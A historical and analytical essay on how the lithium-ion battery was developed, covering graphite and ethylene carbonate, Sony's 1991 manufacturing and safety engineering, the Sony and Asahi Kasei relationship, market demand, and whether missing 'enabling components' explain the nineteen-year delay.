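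### Ethylene carbonate and the film on graphite

Coke worked, but graphite could hold twice as much lithium. In 1990 Jeff Dahn, who led research at Moli Energy, and his colleagues R. Fong and U. von Sacken showed that graphite could take in and release lithium reversibly in a liquid electrolyte with enough ethylene carbonate. Researchers at Sanyo also claimed success with graphite in electrolytes based on this solvent.

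Ethylene carbonate breaks down on the graphite during the first charge, as other carbonates do, but its products form a solid film that sticks to the surface. Emanuel Peled had named this kind of film the solid electrolyte interphase (SEI) in 1979. The film stops further decomposition, as it does on lithium metal, and also keeps solvent molecules out of the gaps between the graphite sheets. Lithium ions shed their solvent at the film's outer surface, cross the film and enter the graphite alone.

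Next to the graphite, the film is mainly dense inorganic compounds, such as lithium carbonate and lithium fluoride, with looser organic material on top. Lithium enters the graphite only at the edges of its sheets. Asenbauer and colleagues cite measurements showing that the film is about 35 nanometres thick at the edges and 7 on the flat faces, although another method found a smaller difference.

The film keeps cracking on lithium metal, but it can last for many cycles on graphite because graphite's sheets move apart by only a tenth. A host anode therefore both stores the lithium and gives the film a fairly stable surface.

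The film permanently uses up some lithium. A rocking-chair cell has no surplus of lithium metal to replace it, so the cell loses capacity. Most of the loss happens on the first charge, with a little more over the next few cycles. Coke also needs a film, since its voltage of about 0.5 V is below the 0.8 V at which carbonates decompose, but its structure can survive in propylene carbonate.

Chemists still do not fully understand why ethylene carbonate works and propylene carbonate does not. The two molecules differ only by one methyl group (a carbon atom with three hydrogens). Two explanations may both be partly right. The first is that when the molecules break down, fragments of ethylene carbonate link into a branched network that seals the graphite surface, while fragments of propylene carbonate form straight chains or small molecules that do not. The second is that, with ethylene carbonate,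 more of the salt's negative ions and less solvent enter the graphite with the lithium, and the salt leaves a better film when it decomposes.

Battery researchers had mostly passed over ethylene carbonate because it melts at about 36 °C, whereas propylene carbonate stays liquid down to about −49 °C. But Yoshino and colleagues tested an ethylene carbonate electrolyte with their anthracene-oil carbon. The carbon took in 0.12 lithium ions per carbon atom, the same as in propylene carbonate, and returned 96.6% of the charge.

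By 1986 Asahi Kasei had tested both graphite and ethylene carbonate. Its results gave it no reason to combine them, because testing a carbon that survives in either solvent can't show which solvent protects graphite. This part of the battery required only the right combination of two existing materials. Someone could have found it by trying graphite in every available solvent, but only if they still thought graphite was worth testing.

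Cells with graphite anodes could store much more energy than those with coke. At the patent's densities for coke and graphite, the active materials of a cobalt oxide cell take up about 107 cubic centimetres per mole of electrons with coke and 71 with graphite. The graphite cell's voltage is also about 0.35 V higher, so it stores roughly 65% more energy per litre of active material. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences gives about 200 Wh/L for the first commercial cells and about 400 Wh/L for the graphite cells that followed. The anode could account for much of that increase, and a slightly higher charging voltage and better use of the space inside the cell for the rest.

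Graphite's low voltage also brings back a little of the danger of lithium metal anodes. When graphite is nearly full, its voltage is only about 0.01 V above that of lithium metal, so if charging pushes ions to the surface faster than they can enter, metal plates onto the outside. According to Asenbauer and colleagues, standard graphite electrodes can release their lithium in about six minutes but need at least an hour to take it in. Coke leaves a wider margin against plating but lowers the cell's voltage somewhat.

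Pure ethylene carbonate was still awkward to use because of its high melting point. In 1993 Dominique Guyomard and Jean-Marie Tarascon reported a mixture of it with dimethyl carbonate, a thinner liquid, that also withstood a 4 V cathode. Sony's first battery, in 1991, had used coke and propylene carbonate, but from 1994 almost all commercial lithium-ion batteries had graphite anodes.

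## Manufacture, safety and demand: Sony's 1991 battery

Asahi Kasei's 1985 patent paired a carbon anode with a lithium cobalt oxide cathode, and Sony's 1991 battery used the same pair. Much of the six years in between went into turning a laboratory cell into one that a factory could make by the million and people could carry safely. Asahi Kasei was badly placed to do this work because it made chemicals, fibres and explosives, and had never made a rechargeable battery.

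### A first batch from Boston

Asahi Kasei's researchers had no machines to coat and wind electrodes, so they could build only crude prototypes. prog.world's *Who invented the lithium-ion battery* describes how Isao Kuribayashi, a research manager at the company, looked for help in the United States. In June 1986 he and a colleague arrived unannounced at Battery Engineering, a tiny firm in a converted truck garage in Boston that built unusual batteries for fighter jets, missile silos and drilling rigs. They brought three cans containing the cathode, anode and electrolyte materials and asked for ordinary cylindrical cells.

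Nikola Marincic, one of the firm's founders, charged $30,000. Two weeks later the visitors flew home with 200 C-size cells, the size used in large torches. They had not told Marincic where they came from, and his employees did not learn until 2020 what they had worked on.

At $150 each, the cells cost far too much for a consumer product. But a small workshop had made them in two weeks, which showed that experienced battery makers could build them. Asahi Kasei still had no way to make the cells cheaply and consistently, and its directors were reluctant to enter an unfamiliar business. According to Asia Business Daily's *'Sony' Camcorder Equipped with the 'Dream Battery'*, the company's researchers did not know where the battery could be used, and no buyer came forward.

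### Coating and winding the electrodes

A lithium-ion cell needs a large electrode area because its organic electrolyte conducts ions tens of times less well than the acid or alkali in older batteries. The Oxford group's cathode worked well at up to 4 mA per square centimetre. At that limit, a device drawing 1 ampere needs 250 square centimetres of cathode, but the inside wall of a C-size can has only about 40. Manufacturers therefore coat each electrode thinly onto a long strip of metal foil, place separators between the strips and roll them up. A strip 5 cm wide and 50 cm long would be enough.

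To make the coating, workers mix the powdered electrode material with a liquid and a binder (a plastic that acts as glue), spread the slurry on the foil, then dry and press it. The coating has to be even because the two electrodes face each other along the whole roll. Where the cathode layer is too thick or the anode layer too thin, charging delivers more lithium than the anode's carbon can hold, and the excess is deposited as metal on its surface.

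The choice of foil also matters because many metals would dissolve at the cathode's 4 V. Yoshino used aluminium, which does not dissolve because a thin protective film forms on its surface. The Japan Prize Foundation counts this foil among his original contributions.

Sony already knew how to coat long strips evenly because it made a lot of magnetic recording tape, which is plastic film coated with magnetic powder and a binder. George Blomgren, a battery consultant, says the company developed its battery within a few years by combining its tape division's coating technology with its battery division's electrochemistry.

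Sony may also have reused the machines. The publisher 1440, summarizing an *IEEE Spectrum* article, says that the popularity of compact discs left Sony with surplus tape-making equipment, and that managers in the battery division saw that it could produce electrode sheets. It is safer to claim that Sony transferred its know-how, because a tape line would have needed changes to handle metal foil and a much thicker coating, and Sony still needed tape for its camcorders. Even if Sony bought every machine new, it had coating experience that Asahi Kasei lacked.

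The cells also had to be very dry. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences lists lithium perchlorate as the salt in Yoshino's electrolyte and lithium hexafluorophosphate as the salt in Sony's. Perchlorate is a strong oxidizer, which makes it a worrying thing to dissolve in a flammable solvent. Hexafluorophosphate avoids that problem but reacts with water:

LiPF₆ + H₂O → LiF + POF₃ + 2 HF

The hydrogen fluoride (HF) attacks the cathode and the protective film on the anode. In a kilogram of electrolyte, 0.1 g of water (0.01% by weight) could produce about 0.2 g of HF. Manufacturers therefore dry the materials thoroughly and assemble the cells in very dry air.

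They also have to keep out stray metal. A speck of iron in the cathode can dissolve at 4 V, cross the electrolyte and plate onto the anode as a needle, which can short-circuit even a cell with no lithium metal.

### Sony's trouble with powder and carbon

The chemist Yoshio Nishi led the Sony team that developed the battery. One of the team's first problems was the cathode powder, Flavell-While reports in *Yoshio Nishi* (2011). The usual method, heating cobalt oxide with lithium carbonate at 950 °C, produced very fine particles with a large surface area. If someone crushed or short-circuited the cell, all the particles in one area could react at once and, at worst, set the battery on fire. Nishi's team got coarser particles by adding slightly more lithium carbonate than the reaction needed and a solution of polyvinyl alcohol, a water-soluble plastic.

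Coarser particles slow charging and discharging if lithium takes too long to reach their centres. At the diffusion rate the Oxford group measured, however, lithium travels the 10 micrometres between the surface and centre of a 20-micrometre particle in about 200 seconds. Sony could therefore use a coarser, safer powder without slowing the battery much.

The anode caused more trouble. Nishi's team found that coke swells as it takes in lithium, which hurts performance. They preferred hard carbon, a disordered carbon that does not swell this way and sometimes holds more lithium than graphite.

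In the laboratory they heated this carbon to between 1,100 and 1,200 °C and then ground it to powder. Because the heated carbon is hard to grind, in the factory they ground it before heating it. The resulting carbon was much less active and barely stuck to the binder. Nobody noticed until the day of the new production line's opening ceremony, which Nishi skipped to work on the problem in the laboratory. An improved binder eventually solved it.

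Accounts disagree on which carbon Sony used first. The Academy and prog.world say the 1991 battery had a coke anode. Nishi connects hard carbon with large-scale production, so hard carbon probably replaced coke soon after the launch.

Nishi later decided that hard carbon had been a mistake. In a talk reported in New Electronics' *Lithium ion remains the technology of choice, says battery pioneer*, he said Sony had judged anode materials only by how much charge they held per gram, when it should also have considered their volume, the cell's average voltage and the charge lost on the first cycle. Customers wanted more energy and moved to batteries with graphite anodes.

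### Preventing fires

A charged lithium-ion cell contains lithium-filled carbon and a flammable solvent, so Sony's engineers built in several protections against misuse. Flavell-While and the Japan Prize Foundation describe the main ones.

| Part | What triggers it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown separator | High temperature | Softens, so its pores close and ions can't cross |
| PTC element (positive temperature coefficient) | High temperature, including heat from a large current | Increases its resistance and so limits the current |
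| Current breaker | Gas pressure | Disconnects the cathode |
| Vent | Gas pressure | Releases gas before the can bursts |

The Foundation credits Yoshino with the separator, a very thin, porous sheet of polyethylene. Polyethylene melts at roughly 130 °C, so the pores can close before the cell gets hot enough to melt lithium. His tests showed that a sheet with the right structure and composition could keep an overheated battery from exploding. But closing the pores only blocks ions, so it does not stop electrons from flowing through metal that already bridges the electrodes, or heat-producing reactions that have already begun.

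Lithium-ion cells also needed tighter charging control than nickel batteries. A sealed nickel-cadmium cell tolerates some overcharging because the oxygen that forms at one electrode reacts at the other. A lithium-ion cell has no similar reaction to absorb the excess. At full charge, about half the lithium is still in the cathode. If charging continues, this lithium leaves too, which damages the cathode and sends the anode up to twice as much lithium as it was designed to hold.

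The charger therefore has to stop the voltage from rising above a fixed limit, 4.1 V in Sony's first cells, and let the current fall. In a pack of several cells connected in series, one cell can exceed the limit before the others do, so the electronics have to monitor each cell separately.

These protections reduced the danger but did not remove it. In the early years, Nishi says, battery engineers went with the sales staff to tell device designers what they could and could not do. Manufacturers later recalled millions of lithium-ion batteries after phones and laptops caught fire. Nishi blames pressure to cut costs and speed up production, as well as designers who ignored the battery makers' specifications.

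### Did Sony develop the battery independently?

Sony had its own battery business before it met anyone from Asahi Kasei. According to *Corporate Info* from Murata, which later bought that business, Sony and the American company Union Carbide formed a joint venture, Sony-Eveready, in February 1975. The partners dissolved the venture in April 1986, and it became Sony Energytec.

A web timeline, *A brief history of Li-ion batteries*, says Union Carbide had been reluctant to research lithium batteries. The timeline says the venture ended in 1984 and links its end to the Bhopal disaster, a deadly gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in India. Murata's date is more reliable because it comes from the history of the factory.

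The start of Sony's lithium-ion work is harder to date. Eisler (2016), in *Cold War computers, California supercars, and the pursuit of lithium-ion power*, puts it in 1985. Nishi joined Sony in 1966 and spent eight years on fuel cells and twelve on materials for audio equipment before turning to lithium-ion batteries, which suggests about 1986.

In the New Electronics article, Nishi says that Sony applied for patents on its approach on 4 July 1980 and then found that Goodenough had filed an application in April. If so, Sony came close to the Oxford cathode on its own. It did not ask for a licence until 1989, and Union Carbide's reluctance might explain part of the delay.

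Asahi Kasei showed Sony its battery in 1987. In prog.world's account, Kuribayashi visited Sony's camcorder division on 21 January and rolled one of the Boston cells across the conference table. Asia Business Daily puts the visit in October. Both accounts draw on Kuribayashi's book, and since several meetings followed, they may describe different meetings. According to the web timeline, the companies signed a non-disclosure agreement that year. Scientists from each company visited the other's laboratories.

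Sources disagree on whether Sony and Asahi Kasei then worked together. Asia Business Daily says that Yoshino's book describes joint development of a battery for 8 mm video cameras. Physics Today's *Goodenough, Whittingham, and Yoshino share 2019 Nobel Prize in Chemistry* also says that Sony worked with Asahi Kasei. According to prog.world, Sony proposed a collaboration and Asahi Kasei refused.

Sony's official history does not mention Asahi Kasei. It describes six competing research projects that were reviewed every month and eliminated one by one until a researcher announced success. A library catalogue's description of Charles Murray's *Long Hard Road* presents Sony and Asahi Kasei as rivals in an intense race to develop an anode.

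Sony and Asahi Kasei seem unlikely to have developed the battery entirely together. Asia Business Daily reports that Sony's announcement threw Asahi Kasei into turmoil, and that researchers there obtained one of the batteries to see what was inside. They found cobalt oxide and carbon, the same materials as in Yoshino's cell. Partners in a joint project would already have known this. Yoshino writes that he does not know exactly how Sony developed its battery.

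It is also doubtful that Sony developed its battery completely independently, because it had seen a working cell by 1987. Battery Technology says that Sony planned to combine Goodenough's cathode with Asahi Kasei's coke anode.

Nishi instead describes reaching the design by elimination. Lithium metal was dangerous, and anodes already loaded with lithium were impractical to mass-produce. The lithium therefore had to come from the electrolyte or the cathode, and the electrolyte could not hold enough. A rough calculation supports him about the electrolyte. A cell storing 200 Wh/L at 3.6 V has to move about two moles of lithium per litre of its volume, but battery electrolytes usually contain about one mole per litre, so the liquid alone would take up twice the volume of the cell.

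Sony's engineers could have followed this reasoning without Asahi Kasei's help. Other Japanese companies were patenting carbon anodes by the mid-1980s. Most likely, Sony was already interested in lithium and learned from Asahi Kasei's cell which combination worked, and Nishi's team then did most of the production engineering between 1987 and 1989.

Sony licensed the cathode. In 1989 one of its executives telephoned the British government laboratory at Harwell, which owned the Oxford patent. Bill McLean, who worked there, recalls that it was unclear what the market would be or how big it might get. Nishi says the licence was exclusive, and Sony sublicensed the patent to more than two dozen other Asian battery makers. Prog.world estimates that Harwell earned at least $50 million and possibly over $100 million.

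Asahi Kasei gave up developing the battery alone and formed a joint venture with Toshiba. Asahi Kasei dates the venture's first commercial battery to 1992, whereas prog.world gives 1993 for the company's market entry. The venture did not last, but The Shashi's *Yoshino Akira fixes the basic structure of the lithium-ion battery* notes that Asahi Kasei kept its basic patents. The company licensed the technology to more than ten manufacturers, according to FCCJ, the magazine of the Foreign Correspondents' Club of Japan.

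### The 1991 battery and its first use

Sony's first lithium-ion battery stored about 80 Wh/kg and 200 Wh/L. By weight, that was 29% of the theoretical maximum for cobalt oxide and coke electrodes.

Sony's first lithium-ion battery stored 80 Wh/kg, clearly more than the roughly 40 to 60 Wh/kg typical of nickel-cadmium cells. Its lead over nickel-metal hydride was less certain, since Eisler gives up to 80 Wh/kg for the nickel-metal hydride batteries developed for cars. The battery companies that told Nishi lithium-ion was premature, and that nickel-metal hydride would come next, had a reasonable case.

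The lithium-ion battery also needed fewer cells for a given voltage. Sony (1994) advertised a longer life and no "memory" effect, meaning that users could recharge a half-empty battery without reducing its capacity. The battery had more room to improve, too, since it did not yet use graphite.

The first device to use Sony's battery was probably a camcorder. Asia Business Daily names the CCD-TR1, an 8 mm Sony model, and the Japan Prize Foundation also says that the battery went into compact video cameras in 1991. Nishi recalls that Sony first expected to use it in audio and video equipment, approached computer makers two or three years after the launch and won over phone makers soon afterwards. According to Yoshino, a few phones of the early 1990s had lithium-ion batteries, and none of these accounts gives a precise enough date to rule out that the first of these phones came before the camcorder.

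Sony gained a lot from making both batteries and cameras. Its Betamax video format had lost to VHS, and it was relying heavily on 8 mm camcorders. A lighter battery could help sell the camera, so it could be worth making even at a high price. Asahi Kasei, by contrast, would have had to persuade another company to redesign a product around an unproven battery from a supplier that had never made one. Despite this advantage, Sony's sales division protested against the project.

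### How demand changed

Three different markets encouraged work on lithium batteries. In the 1970s Exxon expected oil to become scarce and wanted a battery for electric cars, but interest in these cars faded as oil prices fell in the 1980s. Eisler says lithium cobalt oxide would not have suited electric cars anyway, because it cost too much to make in the quantities a car needs.

Portable electronics were creating a new market for small, light rechargeable batteries, and Yoshino dates the strong demand to the early 1980s. He told FCCJ, "Our main focus was camcorders", and admitted that he had not foreseen the growth of mobile phones and personal computers. The Conversation's *Nobel Prize in Chemistry* explains that once manufacturers combined the camera and tape recorder in one device, the battery's weight and running time began to limit the design.

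Phones came later. The portable phones of the mid-1980s weighed around 3 kg and hung from a shoulder strap. Handheld models went on sale in Japan in the early 1990s, mostly with nickel-metal hydride batteries. These phones' analogue circuits ran at 5.5 V, which required five nickel-metal hydride cells or two lithium-ion cells in series.

Digital phones ran at 3 V, so they still needed three nickel-metal hydride cells but only one lithium-ion cell. With a single cell, designers did not have to connect cells in series or manage differences between them. Yoshino says that phone makers soon switched completely to lithium-ion. A change in phone circuits thus gave lithium-ion a large advantage that did not depend on any improvement in the battery.

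Demand helped cause some of the discoveries as well as their adoption. Exxon was willing to develop the titanium disulfide battery because of oil prices, and the market for portable devices gave Yoshino a reason to look for a new anode. But the conducting plastic and carbon fibre he tried came from research that was not about batteries.

Demand had a clearer effect on adoption. Asahi Kasei had 200 working cells in 1986 but no use for them, while Sony needed a better battery for its camcorder and spent several years engineering one. But demand could not make up for an unsafe anode. Moli Energy had a phone company as a customer in 1988, and its lithium metal battery still failed. If Sony had not been interested, another maker of portable devices would probably have adopted the carbon-anode cell within a few years, since other companies also needed lighter batteries.

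### Improvement after 1991

Graphite anodes and a charging voltage of 4.2 V doubled the battery's energy density to about 400 Wh/L within a few years. Flavell-While reports that it had reached 600 Wh/L by 2011. This threefold increase over twenty years averages about 5.6% a year, but the pace was uneven. If graphite cells had reached 400 Wh/L by 1995, energy density grew by only about 2.5% a year over the next sixteen years.

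Gradual improvement still mattered a great deal. Energy per litre rose by half after the switch to graphite, and manufacturers learned to make cells in huge numbers. Murata puts Sony's total shipments at 5 billion cells by April 2015. But the business was competitive, and higher sales did not guarantee large profits. In 2016 Sony agreed to sell its battery operations to Murata for 17.5 billion yen, about 3.5 yen for each cell it had shipped by April 2015.

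Prices fell much faster than energy density rose. FCCJ reports that lithium batteries cost more than ¥100,000 per kilowatt-hour in 2010 and around ¥15,000 by about 2020, a fall of at least 85%, or roughly 17% a year. Annual production grew from 19 gigawatt-hours in 2010 to an estimated 160 in 2019. Larger factories and growing experience probably account for much of the fall in prices, although cheaper materials and stronger competition would also have lowered them.

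At those prices, the cost of a 40 kWh car battery falls from about ¥4 million to ¥600,000. A camcorder battery holds only a few watt-hours, so the same fall in price would save a few hundred yen. In 2017, according to Yoshino, batteries for cars overtook those for portable electronics in total capacity sold. This was about forty years after Exxon showed its titanium disulfide cells at the electric vehicle show in Chicago.

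## Which of these were enabling components, and did they cause the delay?

Nineteen years passed between Whittingham's first idea for the battery at Exxon in 1972 and Sony's product in 1991. One explanation is that nobody could have built a good lithium-ion battery until chemists had made several separate discoveries. Checking this means asking whether each part was essential and also whether waiting for it delayed the battery, because some essential parts were ready long before anyone needed them.

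### What counts as an enabling component

An enabling component is a part or method that meets three conditions:

- The product fails at its job without it.
- More effort on the existing parts would not supply it.
- No available substitute would do.

Both answers depend on what the battery was for and when. Exxon's button cell with a lithium-aluminium anode was good enough for a solar watch but not for a car. A battery for the camcorders of 1991 had to be safe enough for the public, survive hundreds of charges and store more energy than nickel-cadmium.

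Gradual improvement can matter a lot without producing an enabling component. According to *History of the lithium-ion battery*, Sony's first generation of cells stored 80 Wh/kg, the second used hard carbon and stored 120 Wh/kg, and the third used graphite and stored 155 Wh/kg. Energy density almost doubled, but customers were already buying the 80 Wh/kg version.

Thomas Hughes, a historian of technology, used the related term "reverse salient" in his 1983 history of electrification for a part that lags behind the rest of a growing system and holds it back. His main example was Edison's direct current, which lost too much energy over long distances. Edison's three-wire system made distribution cheaper, but the limit on distance remained until alternating current removed it.

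Miao (2024), in *Reverse salient as a nexus of technologies and values in sociotechnical systems*, draws four criteria for a reverse salient from Hughes's work. The component must be out of step with the others, harm the whole system, remain a problem until someone deals with it, and need urgent attention. Miao applies these criteria to lithium batteries and finds that thermal instability was the reverse salient of the 1970s and 1980s. After Sony and others partly solved that problem and sales grew, the supply of lithium and cobalt became another reverse salient.

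An enabling component is one way to fix a reverse salient, the lagging part of a system. Ordinary engineering can also fix one, as when Sony made its cathode powder coarser. Hughes noted that engineers first have to restate a reverse salient as a specific problem they can solve, and they could do this for lithium in at least two ways. Companies that kept lithium metal tried to stop it from growing needles, while Yoshino looked for something else to hold the lithium.

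### Testing the candidates

The table applies the three conditions to six candidates, with the camcorder battery of 1991 as the product.

| Candidate | Does the battery fail without it? | Could work on older parts have supplied it? | Was there a substitute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercalation | Yes | No | None that worked well at room temperature |
| Non-aqueous electrolyte | Yes | No, because water splits | No |
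| Lithium cobalt oxide | Yes, with a coke anode | No, because sulfur limits the voltage | Possibly, from about 1983 |
| Carbon anode | Yes | Not in over ten years of trying | Only heavier or lower-voltage designs |
| Ethylene carbonate | No | No | Coke, which works without it |
| Consumer demand | No, but nobody buys it | Does not apply | Does not apply |

Intercalation and the non-aqueous electrolyte were both enabling components. The electrolyte can't explain any of the delay after 1976, because the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences lists the same salt and solvent, lithium hexafluorophosphate in propylene carbonate, for Whittingham's 1976 cell and Sony's 1991 battery. Titanium disulfide was not an enabling component, since Sony's battery contained none. Exxon's lasting contribution was showing that an intercalation electrode could work in a rechargeable lithium battery.

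The carbon anode is the clearest case. *History of the lithium-ion battery* lists four lithium metal batteries that failed after reaching the market, each with a different cathode, so changing the cathode evidently did not solve the anode's problems. Other safe anodes existed. Around 1986, researchers at Bell Laboratories paired lithium cobalt oxide with molybdenum dioxide and got a working rocking-chair cell, but it gave only 1.8 V, half the voltage of Sony's cell. Carbon was the only available host that was both light and close to lithium metal in voltage.

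Lithium cobalt oxide is harder to judge because Exxon already had LiTiS₂, which also holds lithium from the start. LiTiS₂ with a coke anode would probably have made a safe rechargeable battery without lithium metal. That battery would not have beaten nickel-cadmium, though, because its theoretical energy per kilogram is about the same. Whittingham notes that a cathode of around 4 V loses a smaller share of its energy than a lower-voltage one when paired with a safe anode. Replacing lithium metal with coke lowers the cell's voltage by 0.5 V, which is an eighth of the voltage with cobalt oxide but about a fifth with titanium disulfide.

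Other oxides might have replaced the cobalt compound. The Oxford group extracted even more of the lithium from the nickel version, about 80%, though Eisler describes that material as unstable and hard to prepare. In 1983 Thackeray and Goodenough found that lithium could also move in and out of a manganese oxide with a different crystal structure. Manganese is far more abundant than cobalt, but this cathode stored less energy and tended to dissolve in the electrolyte. So the enabling component was probably the class of high-voltage cathodes that already contain lithium, of which cobalt oxide was the first good example.

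Cobalt oxide was also worse than titanium disulfide in some ways. It conducts electrons less well, so manufacturers have to add carbon powder, and it can release oxygen that feeds a fire. Someone ranking cathodes only by conductivity or stability might have rejected it.

Ethylene carbonate was not an enabling component of the 1991 battery, because Sony sold coke cells without it. Batteries with a graphite anode and a liquid electrolyte did need it, since graphite fell apart in propylene carbonate. The move to graphite was partly a response to the market, because many mobile phones stopped working below 3.0 V and graphite delivers more of its charge above that level than hard carbon does.

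Demand is a condition for selling a battery, not a component of it. Asahi Kasei's 200 cells worked in 1986 although the company had no buyer. But demand helps determine what a component has to do. If nobody had wanted anything lighter than nickel-cadmium, a LiTiS₂ cell might have been good enough, but there would have been little reason to make one.

### How many discoveries were there?

Accounts of the lithium-ion battery usually name three enabling components. *The Nobel Prize in Chemistry 2019* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2019) describes Whittingham's battery, Goodenough's doubling of its potential in 1980, and Yoshino's removal of the pure lithium in 1985. A Nobel Prize can go to at most three people, which favours an account with three steps. This account leaves out the electrolyte, which all three cells needed to work.

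Yoshino also lists three for his 1983 cell, but only the cobalt oxide cathode is on both lists. The other two, Fukui's theory and Shirakawa's conducting plastic, helped Yoshino develop his cell but were not components of the battery Sony sold.

A finer count could add the solvent, the salt, the aluminium foil, the shutdown separator and the film on graphite, bringing the total to eight or more. Some of these were old materials put to a new use. Eisler (2024) reports in *From petroleum to power sources* that, according to industry insiders, manufacturers developed the basic separator plastics in the late 1960s for filters and breathable clothing. A coarser count could include just one discovery, a pair of host materials with very different voltages, one of which already contains lithium.

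None of these counts is wrong, but the number means little without a rule for what qualifies as one discovery. Splitting one discovery into two does not lengthen the history, so anyone who estimates a delay by multiplying the number of discoveries by a typical wait has to use a shorter wait when they divide the history more finely.

### Did the parts have to come in order?

Suppose a technology needs four discoveries, and each takes five years on average once someone starts looking. If the waits are independent and exponentially distributed, each search has about an 18% chance of succeeding in the next year, however long it has already lasted.

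If each search can begin only after the previous one has succeeded, the average total is 5 + 5 + 5 + 5 = 20 years. If all four searches start together, the technology is ready when the slowest one finishes, and the average is

5 × (1/4 + 1/3 + 1/2 + 1) ≈ 10.4 years

When four searches run in parallel, the first success comes after 1.25 years on average. The average wait then grows as fewer searches remain, to 1.67 years for the second success, 2.5 for the third and 5 for the fourth. The wait for the last discovery is nearly half the total. Each extra discovery also adds less time when the searches run in parallel. Eight discoveries would take an average of 40 years in sequence but only 13.6 in parallel.

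These figures are not comparable with the battery's full 19 years, because by 1976 Exxon already had a suitable electrolyte and a working intercalation cathode. The two missing parts were the high-voltage cathode, which Oxford reported in 1980, and the carbon anode, which Yoshino patented in 1985. For two discoveries, the model gives 10 years in sequence and 7.5 in parallel, and these two took nine. But the five-year average is only an assumption, and individual waits vary widely, so the nine years cannot show whether the discoveries had to come in sequence. That depends on whether one actually relied on the other.

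Some of the enabling components did cause delay. Chemists needed a water-free electrolyte before they could test any of these electrodes with lithium. But they didn't need cobalt oxide to develop a carbon anode, because they could test anode materials against lithium metal. Jürgen Besenhard in Munich did this with graphite in the mid-1970s and found that lithium went in and out reversibly, though his solvents broke down quickly, so the cells did not last. Yoshino likewise spent much of 1981 and 1982 improving his plastic anode before he knew about the Oxford cathode.

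The cathode could also have been developed before the anode. Chemists had described lithium cobalt oxide by 1958, the year of Harris's thesis on carbonate solvents, so in principle someone could have tested it in a lithium cell any time after that.

The two electrodes depended on each other in a different way. Researchers could have found either one first, but each was of little use without the other, so they had little reason to look for one until the other existed.

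The model also assumes that people combine the parts as soon as they exist, but Yoshino read the Oxford paper about two years after it was published. This probably delayed him by only a few months, because he began his research in 1981 and did not need a cathode at first.

### What used up the nineteen years

The table divides the time between 1972 and 1991 by what was still missing.

| Period | Years | What was still missing |
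|---|---|---|
| 1972–1980 | 8 | A high-voltage cathode that already contained lithium |
| 1980–1983 | 3 | A test of that cathode with a light, low-voltage host anode |
| 1983–1985 | 2 | An anode that was compact and could stand heat |
| 1985–1991 | 6 | Production methods, safety devices and a committed manufacturer |

Missing science could therefore account for at most the first 13 years. The true figure could be lower because most of the materials already existed. Chemists had cobalt oxide, ethylene carbonate and several kinds of carbon, but didn't know which ones would work together. They might have found out sooner if more people had looked, or if the search had started earlier.

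Weak demand is one reason so few people were looking. For most of the 1970s the main prospective use was the electric car, and Yoshino says market demand for a rechargeable water-free battery began in the late 1970s. But demand alone was not enough, as Moli Energy's failure showed.

Companies seem to have turned the technology down largely because it lacked a safe anode. Battery makers refused to license the Oxford cathode, and Eisler says this was because they had no safe anode to go with it. Miao says Exxon left the business partly because it doubted that such unstable, fire-prone batteries would find a use. If these accounts are right, counting the companies' decisions as a separate cause would count the same delay twice.

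Exxon's later behaviour fits this reading, since the company was willing to make battery parts once other firms had a product that sold. In the mid-1980s its Japanese affiliate Tonen Chemical developed a polyethylene separator, and as lithium-ion sales grew, Exxon came to supply around 35% of the separator market, according to Eisler. But separators, which use a cheap petrochemical by-product, were closer to Exxon's usual business, so this doesn't prove that a safe anode would have kept it in batteries in 1980.

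Poor communication is a plausible cause, but there is less evidence for it. *Exploding the black box*, an article on laptop batteries, argues that battery research and manufacturing have historically been socially and intellectually distant from the devices that batteries power. Sony's advantage from making both batteries and cameras fits this argument. However, the article is mainly about a later crisis in laptops, and battery scientists were in contact with each other. In 1972, Brian Steele organized a meeting in Belgirate, Italy, where leading battery researchers discussed how to control lithium. The paper Yoshino left unread is the best example of poor communication, but that delay was short.

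No further discovery about the electrodes was necessary in the last six years. Slow engineering explains much of that time, but Asahi Kasei spent part of it looking for someone to make or buy the battery, so the effects of engineering and corporate caution are hard to separate.

The missing anode is therefore the best single explanation of the delay up to 1985. Engineering and the search for a manufacturer best explain the rest. Demand affected both periods by changing how many people worked on the problem. If a good carbon anode had been available in 1980, when the Oxford group published its cathode, and a company had wanted to build the battery, it might have gone on sale in about 1986, assuming the engineering still took six years. That would have saved roughly five of the 19 years.

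### Hindsight and simultaneous discovery

The enabling components are easy to list now because we know which battery succeeded. An expert in 1976 would probably have put a way to stop dendrites near the top of the list. Many would have looked to high-temperature batteries instead. Ford had developed a molten sodium-sulfur battery in 1966 and 1967 that ran at about 350 °C. South Africa began work on a related design in 1977, and Daimler-Benz tested it in electric vehicles in the early 1990s. Whittingham says essentially all work on such batteries stopped in 2016 because lithium-ion was so much cheaper and more flexible. If high-temperature batteries had succeeded, historians would now list their solid ceramic electrolyte as an enabling component.

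Histories of the lithium-ion battery also mostly omit the cathodes that its makers never adopted. Yoshino lists fifteen, which suited a lithium metal anode but turned out to be the wrong kind for a carbon one. At the time, work on them looked like steady progress on cathodes.

Hindsight also makes parts seem more necessary than they were. Removing a major part from the winning design nearly always breaks that design, but another design might have done the same job. Without lithium-ion, camcorders would probably have used nickel-metal hydride batteries, which went on sale in 1989. The camcorders would have been heavier or run for less time, but people would still have bought them. So the carbon anode, though essential to the lithium-ion battery, was much less essential to portable electronics in general.

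Several discoveries happened in more than one place at nearly the same time. Exxon and Bell Laboratories both started lithium programmes in 1972. Oxford and Stanford both published on lithium cobalt oxide in 1980. Asahi Kasei and a team from Mitsubishi Petrochemical and Toshiba Battery applied for patents on similar carbons in about 1985. Moli Energy and Sanyo both got graphite to work with ethylene carbonate.

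These pairs suggest that several groups could have found the parts, so losing any one inventor would probably have delayed the battery by a few years at most. They also suggest that more searching would have helped. In the waiting-time model, adding a second independent group for each part halves the average wait, so four parallel discoveries take 5.2 years instead of 10.4. Real groups were less independent, since Exxon and Bell had both hired from Stanford and the groups read many of the same papers. The Oxford and Stanford work on cobalt oxide is better evidence because the two groups wanted the material for different kinds of battery, though only Oxford found the reaction that Sony's battery uses.

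Nearly simultaneous discovery is consistent with the idea of an enabling component. More work on lithium metal did not produce a carbon anode. More work on carbon probably would have produced one sooner, but it was hard to know that carbon deserved the effort. Researchers had a much stronger reason to think so once they knew about a high-voltage cathode that could supply the lithium.

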